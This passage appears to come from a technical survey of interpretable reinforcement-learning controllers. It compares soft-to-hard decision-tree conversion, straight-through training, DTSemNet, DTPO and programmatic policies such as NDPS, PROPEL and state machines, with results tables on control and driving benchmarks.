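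Suppose a node has weights w = (2, 1.9), threshold b = 1 and sharpness α = 1. The state x = (−1, 2) gives w·x − b = −2 + 3.8 − 1 = 0.8, so the soft node sends it right with probability σ(0.8) = 0.69. Crispification drops the weight of 1.9, although it is almost as large as the weight of 2. This leaves the test 2x₁ > 1, or x₁ > 0.5. Since x₁ is −1, the hard node sends the state left.

The dropped weight causes this flip. Replacing only the sigmoid with a step would have kept the state on the right, because 0.8 is positive. Making only that change at every node would produce an oblique tree. But the step also does damage when the actions are continuous, because it removes the smooth range of commands between the leaf values.

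### What the conversion costs

Silva and colleagues trained soft trees on four tasks and converted the best ones into hard trees. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) and *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) later applied the same conversion to their own soft trees.

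| Study | Task | Soft tree | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | CartPole | 500 | 499.5 |
| Silva and colleagues | LunarLander | 98 | −88 |
| Silva and colleagues | Wildfire tracking | −32 | −36 |
| Paleja and colleagues | Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 5 |
| Paleja and colleagues | LunarLander (continuous) | 226 | −452 |
| Paleja and colleagues | Lane keeping | 465 | −43,526 |
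| Paleja and colleagues | Figure-8 traffic | 1,033 | 323 |
| Marton and colleagues | CartPole | 500 | 128 |
| Marton and colleagues | Acrobot | −77 | −205 |
| Marton and colleagues | Pendulum | −310 | −1,343 |

The inverted pendulum is the simplest example of the problem. The soft tree had only two leaves, so the force it applied was a smooth function of a weighted sum of the four inputs, and it kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps. The converted hard tree tested one input and switched between two fixed forces, and the pole fell after about five steps.

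In lane keeping, the reward is at most 1 per step and falls as the car moves away from the centre of its lane. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so a return of −43,526 means an average of −87 per step or worse, and the car must have ended up far off the road.

It is difficult to predict how much return a soft tree will lose when it is converted to a hard one. On CartPole, Silva and colleagues' trees lost almost none, while Marton and colleagues' trees lost three quarters. One possible reason is that Silva and colleagues converted the best agents from a search over many tree sizes. Conversion also does less damage when one weight dominates each node, because dropping the smaller weights then changes little.

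Silva and colleagues stress that their converted CartPole tree scored seven times as high as an ordinary tree fitted to recorded states and actions, which scored 66. But they fitted the ordinary tree by behaviour cloning, a weak form of imitation. Paleja and colleagues tested both behaviour cloning and DAgger on continuous LunarLander. The cloned tree, fitted to the network's own episodes, scored −286 with 256 leaves, while a DAgger tree scored 185 with 32. Comparing against a cloned tree therefore exaggerates the advantage of avoiding imitation.

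### The straight-through trick

Plain gradient descent can't train the splits of a hard tree because each split is a step function, which is flat on both sides of its jump. A small change to a split's weights usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't move.

The straight-through trick uses the hard value to compute the output and the soft value to compute the gradient. Paleja and colleagues write it as

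h = h_hard + h_soft − stop(h_soft),

where stop(·) returns the number unchanged but makes the training software treat it as a constant. The two soft terms cancel in the output, leaving h_hard. In the gradient, h_hard and the stopped term contribute nothing, leaving the slope of h_soft.

The node from the earlier example shows how this lets training change which input a hard tree tests. The hard choice between the two inputs is (1, 0), because 2 is larger than 1.9. The soft choice is the softmax of the two weights, (0.525, 0.475). The node's score is 2x₁ − 1 = −3, so the state goes left during training as well, and the agent experiences the consequences.

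If going right would have been better, the update should raise the score. The straight-through gradient of the score is about −2.4 for the weight of 2 and +1.4 for the weight of 1.9. A step of 0.05 along this gradient changes the weights to about 1.88 and 1.97. The node now tests x₂ instead of x₁ and sends the state right.

Paleja and colleagues built interpretable continuous control trees (ICCTs) on this trick, using it to choose which input each node tests, which branch the state takes, and which inputs each leaf uses. Each leaf holds a linear rule, and the designer fixes in advance how many inputs it uses, from none (a constant command) to all of them. Like SMoSE, ICCTs are trained with soft actor-critic.

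Paleja and colleagues also trained soft trees with full linear rules at the leaves and crispified them. The resulting trees have exactly the same form and number of parameters as ICCTs with full linear leaves, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the conversion. The converted trees scored −127 on the continuous LunarLander and −39,826 in lane keeping, while the ICCTs scored 300 and 477. A hard tree of this form can therefore control both systems well, but crispification did not produce one.

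The way the gradient is computed also affects performance. Paleja and colleagues tried a common alternative, adding random noise to the hard choices during training, and the return of ICCTs with one input per leaf fell from 190 to 113 on LunarLander. When they removed the noise from the finished tree, the return fell to −20.

The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm can also matter. Silva and colleagues analysed a soft tree with one threshold on a chain of four states, where the best policy moves right below 2.5 and left above it. Q-learning, which fits the tree to the value of each action, had five thresholds where the average update was zero, only one of which was the best. A policy gradient, which adjusts the action probabilities directly, had one such threshold, at about 2.47. Silva and colleagues therefore recommend policy gradients for trees, though the example is tiny.

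### What ICCT's linear leaves add

The table gives returns on the continuous LunarLander, averaged over five training runs.

| Controller | Leaves | Parameters | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT, constant leaves | 32 | 157 | 192 |
| ICCT, one input per rule | 8 | 69 | 190 |
| ICCT, two inputs per rule | 8 | 101 | 258 |
| ICCT, three inputs per rule | 8 | 133 | 276 |
| ICCT, full linear rules | 8 | 165 | 300 |
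| Plain tree fitted by DAgger | 32 | 126 | 185 |
| Small network | – | 222 | 289 |
| Large network | – | 68,610 | 298 |

Eight full linear rules match the large network, while 32 constant leaves fall more than 100 points short. When Paleja and colleagues fixed each rule at two inputs, increasing the number of leaves from 2 to 32 raised the return only slightly, so on this task improving the rule in each region helps more than adding regions. The small network comes close to the large one with 222 parameters, so the task doesn't need a large model.

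The trees with one input per rule are easy to read. In one of them, a branch applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above 0. The main engine command is then 2.1 × angle + 0.2, and the side engine command is 9.8 × angle − 0.5. But this simplicity lowers the return by about 110 points.

A plain DAgger tree performs competitively on three of the six tasks. All three are traffic simulations in which one car adjusts its speed, and in one case its lane, to smooth the flow of the others. On a single-lane ring road, the DAgger tree scored 121.5 and the large network 121.7. On a multi-lane ring, it scored 1,249, close to the best ICCT's 1,281. On a figure-8 road, it scored 1,114 with 16 leaves, higher than every ICCT (at most 1,089) and the large network (1,104). It scored lower in lane keeping (395 against 478 for the large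 network) and on the inverted pendulum (777 against 1,000).

Paleja and colleagues say that ICCTs outperform networks by 33% on the multi-lane ring. That figure is relative to the average of three networks, two of which did badly. The best of the three scored 1,240, and the ICCT beat it by only about 3%.

### Avoiding the conversion does not secure the return

Marton and colleagues' method, SYMPOL, trains hard axis-aligned trees with fixed actions or constant commands at the leaves. It uses the straight-through trick with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. Each node stores a separate threshold for every input, so if training switches a node from testing speed to testing angle, it already has a threshold for angle.

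As with soft trees, changes near the root make training unstable. As training proceeds, SYMPOL therefore collects more experience before each update, up to 128 times the initial amount, and enlarges its training batches at the same rate. Marton and colleagues found that removing any of these measures lowered the average return. The trees have a maximum depth of 7, but many branches are redundant, and pruning them leaves about 50 nodes on average.

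SYMPOL deploys the same tree that it trains, so it has no conversion loss. Marton and colleagues measured the change in return between the trained and deployed models in units of the typical spread. The change was close to zero for SYMPOL and about 3 for converted soft trees.

The return can still be poor. SYMPOL matched the network's 500 on CartPole and came close on Acrobot (−80 against −72) and a continuous version of MountainCar (94 against 95). But it scored −323 against −191 on Pendulum, and −57 against 241 on LunarLander. The soft tree in that study scored only −124 on LunarLander before crispification, so the conversion wasn't the only obstacle there.

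SYMPOL did better on grid tasks, where a threshold can separate one kind of object from another. On a version of LavaGap, in which the agent must avoid lava, SYMPOL scored 0.95 and the network 0.76. Trees distilled from a network scored 0.46 at depth 5 and 0.80 at depth 8. Direct training has a clear advantage when the teacher is weak.

Reading one of these trees also revealed a flaw that its return did not show. On DistShift, another grid task with lava, the tree reached the goal every time, but its tests showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it on random layouts, the new tree tested for the goal itself and solved those layouts.

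### An oblique tree as an exact network

The straight-through gradient is the gradient of a different function from the one that produced the output, so it can point in the wrong direction. *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and colleagues, 2024) avoids this for discrete actions with DTSemNet, a network that makes exactly the same choices as a hard oblique tree. The network's output changes gradually with its weights, so ordinary gradient descent can train it.

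Each node i of the tree computes I_i = A_i·x + b_i and sends the state right if I_i is positive. The network computes the same number and passes it to two units, max(0, I_i) and max(0, −I_i). One equals |I_i| and the other is zero. Each leaf's score is the sum of all these units except, for each node on the leaf's path, the unit that is positive when the state branches away from that leaf.

Consider a tree with a root and two nodes below it. For some state, the root's value is 0.5, the left node's is −3 and the right node's is −0.2. The state goes right at the root and then left. The units add up to 0.5 + 3 + 0.2 = 3.7, and the leaves score as follows:

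- left, left: 3.7 − 0.5 = 3.2
- left, right: 3.7 − 0.5 − 3 = 0.2
- right, left: 3.7
- right, right: 3.7 − 0.2 = 3.5

The leaf that the tree selects always has the highest score, because the state passes every test on its path and nothing is subtracted from its score. Every other leaf loses a positive amount, because the state fails at least one test on its path. That amount also shows how far the state is from reaching the leaf, which gives gradient descent a useful signal.

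Several leaves can share an action, so an action's score is the highest score among its leaves, and the controller picks the action with the highest score. PPO trains this network as it would an ordinary neural policy, exploring by sampling actions at random according to their scores. The network is therefore equivalent to the tree only when it always picks the top-scoring action, which it doesn't do during training.

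On the discrete LunarLander, a DTSemNet tree with 32 leaves scored 252, while a network with about as many parameters scored 245. Panda and colleagues report that VIPER needed more than 1,300 leaves to exceed 200. The trees differ less in how much a person would have to read than in their number of leaves. The DTSemNet tree's oblique tests contain 279 numbers, as many as the tests in Ding and colleagues' soft tree of the same depth. A plain tree with 1,300 leaves has 1,299 tests with 2 numbers each, or about 2,600 numbers.

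### Bipedal Walker and the 2026 revision

For continuous actions, Panda and colleagues gave each leaf a linear rule, as in an ICCT. The winning leaf's rule then computes the output, but choosing that leaf is again a step function. The 2024 version of DTSemNet therefore used the straight-through trick once, at the output, whereas an ICCT uses it at every node.

Panda and colleagues compared the methods at three depths on Bipedal Walker, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to walk. For this test, they added linear leaves to Dense Gradient Trees (DGT), an earlier kind of oblique tree that also uses the trick at every node.

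| Depth | DTSemNet | ICCT | DGT with linear leaves | Network of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 310 | 301 | 121 | 221 |
| 7 | 315 | 177 | 163 | 297 |
| 8 | 307 | 112 | 245 | 315 |

A tree of depth 8 can represent anything that a tree of depth 6 can, because the extra tests can lead to identical leaves. ICCT's fall from 301 to 112 must therefore come from training. Panda and colleagues attribute it to the accumulated straight-through approximations, and DTSemNet's steady results fit that explanation.

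None of these trees would be easy to read. With 24 inputs and four motor commands, a DTSemNet tree of depth 7 has 127 tests and 128 leaves, which together hold about 16,000 numbers. The network of similar size has about 15,400.

Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, removed the remaining straight-through step, with which they identify two problems. First, the gradient for the tests depends on the outputs of all the leaves, including those the state is far from reaching. Second, each state trains only the rule of the leaf it reaches, so the neighbouring rules still handle that state badly. Moving the state to a neighbouring leaf then increases the error at first, even if that leaf would eventually suit it better, so the tree ends up relying on a few leaves.

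An experiment on a regression dataset supports this. In one run with a 32-leaf tree, straight-through training left 8 leaves with more than 180 data points each, while the new method left 20. In another test, Panda and colleagues copied a tree and reset only the two weights of its root. Straight-through training settled on the wrong weights, while the new method moved steadily towards the right ones.

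The new method uses a solution from mixtures of experts. It blends the rules of the four highest-scoring leaves, weighted by a softmax of their scores, and trains those rules and the tests together. It then reduces the number of blended leaves to one. With a single leaf, the tests receive no gradient, so the method freezes them and adjusts only the linear rules. In reinforcement learning, it repeats this cycle at every update, and the hard tree always collects the experience.

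The improvement is small. On the continuous LunarLander, the return rose from 277 to 282, compared with 276 for the network. On Bipedal Walker, it rose from 315 to 325, compared with 315 for the network. The new training loop adds phases to each update, which may account for part of the gain.

Panda and colleagues call the method approximation-free because the gradient is always that of the function that produced the output. But training changes the tests only while the tree blends at least two leaves, and during those steps the model still differs slightly from the hard tree that controls the machine. The method works because it corrects for this difference throughout training, whereas crispification makes one large change at the end.

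### Refitting the tree instead of differentiating it

Decision tree policy optimisation (DTPO) never computes a gradient through the tree. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, use the gradient only to decide what the next tree should predict. The method starts from a single leaf that gives every action the same probability, and repeats these steps:

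1. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps and estimate how much better or worse each action turned out than expected.
2. For each visited state, shift the action probabilities in the direction that would raise the return.
3. Fit a new regression tree to the shifted probabilities with a CART-style algorithm.
4. Keep the new tree if it improves the training objective. Otherwise, keep the old one.

Suppose the tree gives "left" and "right" probabilities of 0.5 each in some state, and going right turned out 1 unit better than expected. For that state's part of the objective alone, the gradient is +0.5 for "right" and −0.5 for "left". Adding these values to the logarithms of the probabilities and applying a softmax gives targets of 0.73 and 0.27. The new tree must fit thousands of such targets with a limited number of leaves, so it can choose completely different tests from the old tree.

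DTPO's tests are already hard, but its leaves hold probabilities, so the final tree still has to be converted. DTPO does this by keeping only the most probable action in each leaf, which is the third step of crispification. It also evaluates the converted tree every ten rounds and returns the best one, so a bad conversion at the end does no harm.

Vos and Verwer limited both DTPO and VIPER to 16 leaves. On CartPole, DTPO scored 494 and VIPER 367. On a version of Pendulum with two actions, DTPO scored −628 and VIPER −207. VIPER imitates a network trained by Q-learning, and such networks averaged only 306 on CartPole in that study, which explains much of VIPER's lower score there. On Pendulum the networks averaged −154, and VIPER came much closer to that level than DTPO did. The gaps were smaller on the other control tasks, with DTPO slightly ahead on Acrobot and VIPER ahead on a task in which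 the cart must first swing the pole up.

### Is it the form or the training?

A richer tree trained by reinforcement learning often beats a plain tree fitted by imitation, but the two differ in both the kind of tree and the training method. The LunarLander results let us roughly separate these effects. The discrete results below come from the 2024 comparison by Panda and colleagues, and the continuous ones from Paleja and colleagues.

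| Actions and form of tree | Fitted by imitation | Trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete, axis-aligned, depth 5 | 87 (VIPER) | −85 (ICCT) |
| Discrete, oblique, depth 5 | not tested | 184 (DGT), 252 (DTSemNet) |
| Continuous, constant leaves, 32 leaves | 185 (DAgger) | 192 (ICCT) |
| Continuous, full linear leaves, 8 leaves | not tested | 300 (ICCT) |

In the table, changing only the training method gives no consistent gain. With constant leaves, the 7-point difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either average. With discrete actions, imitation was far better than direct training. Marton and colleagues found the opposite on LunarLander, where SYMPOL scored −57 and an imitation tree of depth 8 scored −150. Imitation trees of similar depth scored 87 in one study and −150 in another, so the quality of the imitation must vary a great deal between studies.

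The right-hand column shows large gains from richer forms. Replacing constant leaves with linear rules added 108 points while using a quarter as many leaves. Replacing axis-aligned tests with oblique ones added about 270 points when both methods used the straight-through trick, though ICCT and DGT also differ in other ways. Replacing DGT's approximate gradient with DTSemNet's exact one added another 68 points without changing the form.

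The two untested cells matter most for distillation. If an oblique tree or a tree with linear leaves can earn a high return, imitation might find it too, but these studies did not test this. DTSemNet would be a natural student because it learns from labelled data as easily as from rewards. On eight standard classification datasets, Panda and colleagues found it more accurate than DGT, CART and another leading method for oblique trees.

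## Programs with modes, memory and reusable parts

A programmatic policy is a controller written in a small programming language. Nearly every surrogate so far computes its action from the current observation alone, but a program can also store earlier readings, switch between modes, repeat commands in a loop, or call the same subroutine from several places. The language's grammar defines what can appear at each point in a program. A decision tree is also a program, in a language with only if-then tests and fixed actions.

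### A controller that remembers its mode

Suppose a train must leave one station and stop at the next. Its controller reads the speed and whether a beacon on the track is beside the train. A program with two modes can do this:

- In "approach" mode, accelerate below 5 metres per second and coast otherwise. Switch to "brake" mode when the beacon is beside the train.
- In "brake" mode, brake until the train stops, then hold it there.

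The program switches modes at the beacon, and the mode is all it has to store. At 3 metres per second with no beacon alongside, the program accelerates if the train has just set off and brakes if it has already passed the beacon. A memoryless tree receives the same readings in both cases, so it has to give the same command. The failure is clearest at a standstill, where the readings at the two stations are identical, so any tree that starts the train at the first station will also start it at the second.

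Giving the tree its own previous command as an extra input can sometimes replace the memory. The tree can then keep braking because it was already braking. Harder tasks need more than one remembered command. *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (2022) notes that a controller that sees only part of the state may need arbitrary memory. Limiting a program to a few modes therefore gives up some return in exchange for readability.

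### Filling in a sketch

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, distilled a neural racing driver into a short program. The driver steers and accelerates a car in TORCS, a racing simulator, using 29 sensors. The space of possible programs is far too large to search blindly, so a person first writes a sketch, which fixes the program's general shape and leaves holes for the search to fill. The sketch here is

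if ? then PID(?) else PID(?),

where each branch may contain further conditions. PID stands for proportional-integral-derivative, a standard kind of feedback controller that tries to hold a sensor at a target value:

command = c₁·(target − latest reading) + c₂·(sum of target − reading over the last five readings) + c₃·(previous reading − latest reading).

The search has to find the conditions, the sensors, the targets and the coefficients. For the accelerator, it found a program that uses only two sensors. If the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line, the target engine speed is 0.44, and 0.40 otherwise. The coefficients are 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79 in both branches.

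The stored readings strongly affect this program's command. Suppose the target is 0.44 and the engine speed has been 0.40 for five steps. The command is 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.16. If the engine speed was 0.39 until the last step and has just risen to 0.40, the third term contributes 48.79 × (−0.01) = −0.49 and the command falls to −0.33. The current reading is 0.40 in both cases, so a rule that used only current readings would give the same command in both.

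The search algorithm, NDPS (neurally directed program search), works as follows:

1. Train the neural teacher by reinforcement learning and record one of its laps.
2. List program templates that fit the sketch, short ones first, and tune their numbers so that their commands come close to the teacher's. Run the closest programs in the simulator and keep the one with the highest reward.
3. Drive a lap with the current program, and ask the teacher what it would have done at each step. Add the answers to the data, as in DAgger.
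4. List templates similar to the current program, tune their numbers on the enlarged data, and keep the program closest to the teacher.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

The tuning uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far and uses it to choose the next setting. The table gives average lap times and average reward per time step on two tracks.

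| Controller | CG-Speedway-1 lap | Reward | Aalborg lap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0:54 | 118.4 | 1:50 | 71.2 |
| NDPS program | 1:02 | 115.3 | 2:39 | 54.9 |
| NDPS program without conditions | 1:02 | 115.3 | 2:45 | 52.8 |
| Program found without a teacher | 2:07 | 58.7 | none | – |

The program earned 97% of the teacher's reward on the easier track and 77% on Aalborg, where its laps took 45% longer. These ratios are not adjusted for the reward random driving would earn, because Verma and colleagues don't report it. The program's conditions made almost no difference on the easier track and saved six seconds on Aalborg, so a single PID rule for each command accounted for most of its performance.

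The result depended on imitation. Without a teacher, the search found a slow program on one track and none on the other. Twelve hours of searching also produced no program that could finish a lap when the search had no sketch or used data only from the teacher's laps.

The program steered much more smoothly than the network. The standard deviation of its steering commands was 0.13 on the easier track, against 0.60 for the network. Verma and colleagues also proved a one-step property of the accelerator program: if the engine speed has changed by less than 0.006 in total over the last few readings, the command changes by less than 0.49. This property does not guarantee that the car stays on the track.

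### Improving the network and the program in turn

A teacher trained without regard to the student may drive in ways that no short program can copy. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with PROPEL, which keeps the teacher close to the program. Its teacher is the current program plus a small neural correction:

teacher(s) = program(s) + λ·network(s),

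where λ is a small constant. PROPEL alternates between two steps. First it holds the program fixed and trains the network by reinforcement learning to improve the sum. Then it fits a new program to the sum with DAgger, which it calls projection, and discards the network. After several rounds, the program alone is the controller. Verma and colleagues prove that errors made in the projections do not accumulate from round to round, although the proof assumes a convex cost, which real control tasks rarely have.

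They tested two kinds of student: programs in a language like that of NDPS, and regression trees like those of VIPER. The table gives the median lap time in seconds over 25 training runs and, in brackets, the share of runs that crashed. A dash means that more than half the runs crashed.

| Track | Network | NDPS program | VIPER tree | PROPEL program | PROPEL tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 79 (24%) | 108 (24%) | 84 (24%) | 94 (4%) | 78 (4%) |
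| E-Road | 90 (28%) | 127 (28%) | 88 (28%) | 119 (4%) | 79 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 101 (40%) | 163 (40%) | 111 (40%) | 147 (12%) | 110 (16%) |
| Ruudskogen | – (68%) | – (68%) | – (68%) | 125 (16%) | 119 (24%) |
| Alpine-2 | – (92%) | – (92%) | – (92%) | 257 (16%) | 236 (36%) |

The NDPS programs and VIPER trees crashed as often as the networks they copied, presumably because imitating a network that can't finish a lap produces a controller that can't either. PROPEL crashed far less often. This may be largely because it started from a slow hand-written PID controller, which never crashed but took 313 seconds to lap G-Track. When PROPEL started from a trained network instead, it also failed on several tracks.

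PROPEL's trees lapped faster than its programs on all five tracks, so the programs' richer language did not produce the best return here. On the three tracks that the network could usually finish, the trees matched or beat the network on two, while the programs were 19% to 46% slower than the network on all three. The programs generalised best to unfamiliar tracks, followed by the trees and then the network. When Verma and colleagues ran each program on the four tracks it had not trained on, the median run finished in 10 of the 20 combinations of training and test track, against 2 of 20 for the network.

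### Adapting the teacher to a state machine

NDPS and PROPEL programs remember a few past readings but have no modes. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) learns state machines, in which each mode has its own simple rule for the action and can have a condition for switching to any other mode. The rules are constants or simple proportional controls, and the conditions compare individual inputs with thresholds.

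One example drives a car out of a tight parking space:

- Drive forward and to the left until the car in front is within 0.31.
- Reverse to the right until the car behind is within 0.33, then drive forward again.
- Once clear of the car in front, drive forward and to the right until the car is parallel to the lane.

The first two modes form a loop. A narrower gap only requires more repetitions of the loop, so a program learned on wide gaps can also handle narrower ones. Inala and colleagues call this inductive generalisation.

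Ordinary distillation is poorly suited to such a program. A list of states and actions does not show which mode the student should be in, and a teacher that improvises a different manoeuvre each time gives the student no loop to find. The method therefore adapts the teacher as well as the student:

1. For each of several starting positions, a numerical optimiser finds a plan, which is a fixed sequence of actions with a duration for each.
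2. The student works out which parts of the plans belong to the same mode, then fits each mode's action and switching conditions. It uses expectation-maximisation, as MoËT does.
3. The optimiser revises each plan τ to maximise λ·R(τ) + log p(τ | student), where R(τ) is the plan's reward, p(τ | student) is the probability that the student would produce that plan, and λ sets the balance between them.
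4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat.

The second term in step 3 draws the teacher towards plans that the state machine can express. In one example with two starting positions, the teacher reached the best possible reward of 0 both times. The student scored −0.30 and −0.36 after the first round, and −0.15 and −0.04 after the second.

The teacher is an optimiser with a model of the car's motion, so this is imitation but not distillation of a neural network. Inala and colleagues compared the state machines with networks trained separately by reinforcement learning on six tasks. The test versions of the tasks were harder than the training versions, with changes such as narrower parking gaps, longer obstacle courses or heavier pendulums. For each method they kept the best of five training runs and measured how often it reached the goal safely. The state machines succeeded every time on the test versions of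 four tasks. On the other two, both quadcopter courses, they sometimes crashed near the end. The networks mostly did well in training but poorly in the tests. They did generalise on the pendulum and on a swimming robot, but took longer to reach the goal.

All the state machines had at most four modes. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) warns that the complexity of a state machine can grow with the square of the number of modes. Four modes allow 12 switching conditions, and twenty allow 380. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) puts a whole readable program in each mode, so each mode can handle more complicated behaviour.

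### Learning the structure without a teacher

Qiu and Zhu, in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles* (2022), learn a program's structure and numerical parameters together from the reward. Where the grammar offers a choice, such as between a plain command and a further condition, their method gives every option a weight and runs the weighted blend. The blend changes smoothly with the weights, so a policy gradient can train them alongside the program's other parameters. The method must then select a single program from the blend, which resembles converting a soft tree into a hard one. Programs can also reuse previously learned skills as building blocks for new tasks. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), object that this line of work depends on carefully designed low-level building blocks.

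LEAPS, the method in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, produces programs that can include loops. The programs control Karel, a simple robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. They can use "while", "repeat" and "if", with conditions such as "the cell in front is clear". LEAPS first trains a neural network to translate between programs and points in a continuous space, with similarly behaving programs placed close together. For a new task, it searches that space for a point that translates into a program with a high return. That program is the finished controller and runs without the network.

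A program found this way can't be much more complicated than the randomly generated ones used to learn the space. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2023) therefore train a second policy to pick several programs from the space and run them one after another (*Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs*). The policy receives a reward after each program, so it can learn which parts of a long solution worked, whereas LEAPS gets only one return for the whole program.

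None of these three methods has a teacher, so their results are not evidence about distillation.

### Trees as editable Python

INTERPRETER, the method of Kohler and colleagues, distils a neural controller into Python code. The code is an oblique tree without loops or modes. Each test compares one input, or the difference between two inputs, with a threshold. Many of the differences are easy to interpret. In the Atari games, the inputs include each object's current and previous position, which gives the tree a memory of one step. One difference is then the distance between a paddle and the ball, and another is how fast the paddle is moving.

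Before fitting the tree, INTERPRETER computes the difference between every pair of inputs and gives these differences to CART as extra inputs. It fits ten trees in a DAgger loop, keeps the one with the highest return, and writes it out as nested if-else statements. The number of differences grows quickly with the number of inputs. The game Seaquest has 172 inputs, which form 14,706 pairs, but removing inputs that never change leaves 54 inputs and 1,431 pairs.

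Kohler and colleagues report returns mostly in plots, as shares of the teacher network's return. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the network on six of eight Atari games, while axis-aligned trees did not come close even with many nodes. In the simulated robot tasks, the programs matched the network on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed on Walker2d and Hopper. Ringer and Tokic's much larger plain trees lost almost half of their teacher's return on HalfCheetah. The teachers differed, but the comparison suggests that even very simple slanted tests can help. VIPER's weighting of important states made no difference on average, contrary to what Bastani and colleagues had found on their own version of Pong.

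The main advantage of the Python form is that people can edit it. Kohler and colleagues give three examples:

- In Seaquest, the player is meant to rescue divers, but the reward comes mostly from shooting enemies, and both the network and its copy ignored the divers. After a person added a rule to go up when a diver is present, the program rescued at least one diver in 98.5% of games, compared with 18.6% before.
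- In Pong, one of six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball. The program therefore played worse against an opponent that stopped moving after each shot. Replacing that input with the ball's height fixed the problem without retraining.
- In Tennis, a program with 64 nodes fell short of the network. Two programs of 32 nodes, one for each side of the net, with a single test to choose between them, did better than one program of 64.

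In a survey, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated INTERPRETER's Pong program as more interpretable than the output of three other methods. Participants were told they did not have to read the policies carefully, so the ratings measure first impressions, not whether participants could predict what the program would do.

### Do programs generalise better?

The claim that programs generalise better than networks rests largely on experiments such as those on racing, Karel and parking. In the original NDPS study, for example, programs finished laps on four unfamiliar tracks where the network crashed. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments with networks trained differently. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, they argue that much of the gap came from how the networks were trained and what the networks could observe.

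For racing, they suspected that the programs survived sharper bends simply because they drove more slowly. The reward for a car with speed V, at an angle θ to the track and a distance d from its centre, is

β·V·cos θ − |V·sin θ| − V·|d|.

When the car points straight along the track, this equals V·(β − |d|), so driving faster increases the reward only while |d| is less than β. The original experiments used β = 1. With β = 0.5, this limit is half as far from the centre line, and the network learns to drive carefully.

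| Track | NDPS program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76% finished) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69% finished) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (all finished) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (all finished) |

The careful networks trained on Aalborg were faster than the program on all three of their tracks. But the percentages count only networks that learned to finish a lap of their training track, which were 13 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg. A network can match the program's generalisation, but getting such a network would require training several and discarding those that fail.

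PROPEL's results are consistent with this explanation, since its trees drove faster than its programs but generalised less well. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that faster programs, if the search found them, would also fail on new tracks, but they did not test this.

On Karel, the difference came from the observations. LEAPS programs receive only the cells around the robot as input, while one of the original networks received the whole grid, which looks entirely different at larger sizes. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network the same local view as the programs, plus its last action. The last action matters because a robot can see exactly the same surroundings going up a staircase as going down. The table shows average returns (maximum 1) on the small training grids and on 100 by 100 grids.

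| Task | LEAPS program | Network, whole grid | Network, local view and last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 / 0.21 | 0.32 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.00 | 0.59 / 0.04 |

The small network did at least as well as the programs on every task and grid size. Its success shows that one remembered action was enough for the first four tasks, so they barely test whether a controller can use loops or richer memory. The result also shows the value of the local view, which the designers of the programming language chose.

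Parking is the hardest task for both state machines and networks. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines with the method of Inala and colleagues, along with 15 networks, and ran each on 100 starting positions. The state machines succeeded in 26% of training cases and 16% of test cases, while the networks succeeded in 86% and 18%. Two state machines solved every case, including all the narrower test gaps, so the loop generalises when the method finds it, but the method seldom does. Six of the networks solved all the training cases, but none solved all the test cases. Inala and colleagues had reported only the best of five runs, which did not show how often the method fails.

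Rajabpour and colleagues propose a test that should favour programs more clearly, a maze with few walls, where the robot can't reach the exit just by following a wall. A language model wrote a Python program that searches the maze using a queue of cells to visit. The program solved every maze of both sizes tested, while a recurrent network solved about one in ten. But the program reads the full wall map and the goal's position, whereas the task as described lets a robot sense only the cells around it. The comparison therefore has the same flaw that Rajabpour and colleagues identify in earlier work, and it doesn't show that the network failed because it lacked a queue.

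### Programs found by search instead of imitation

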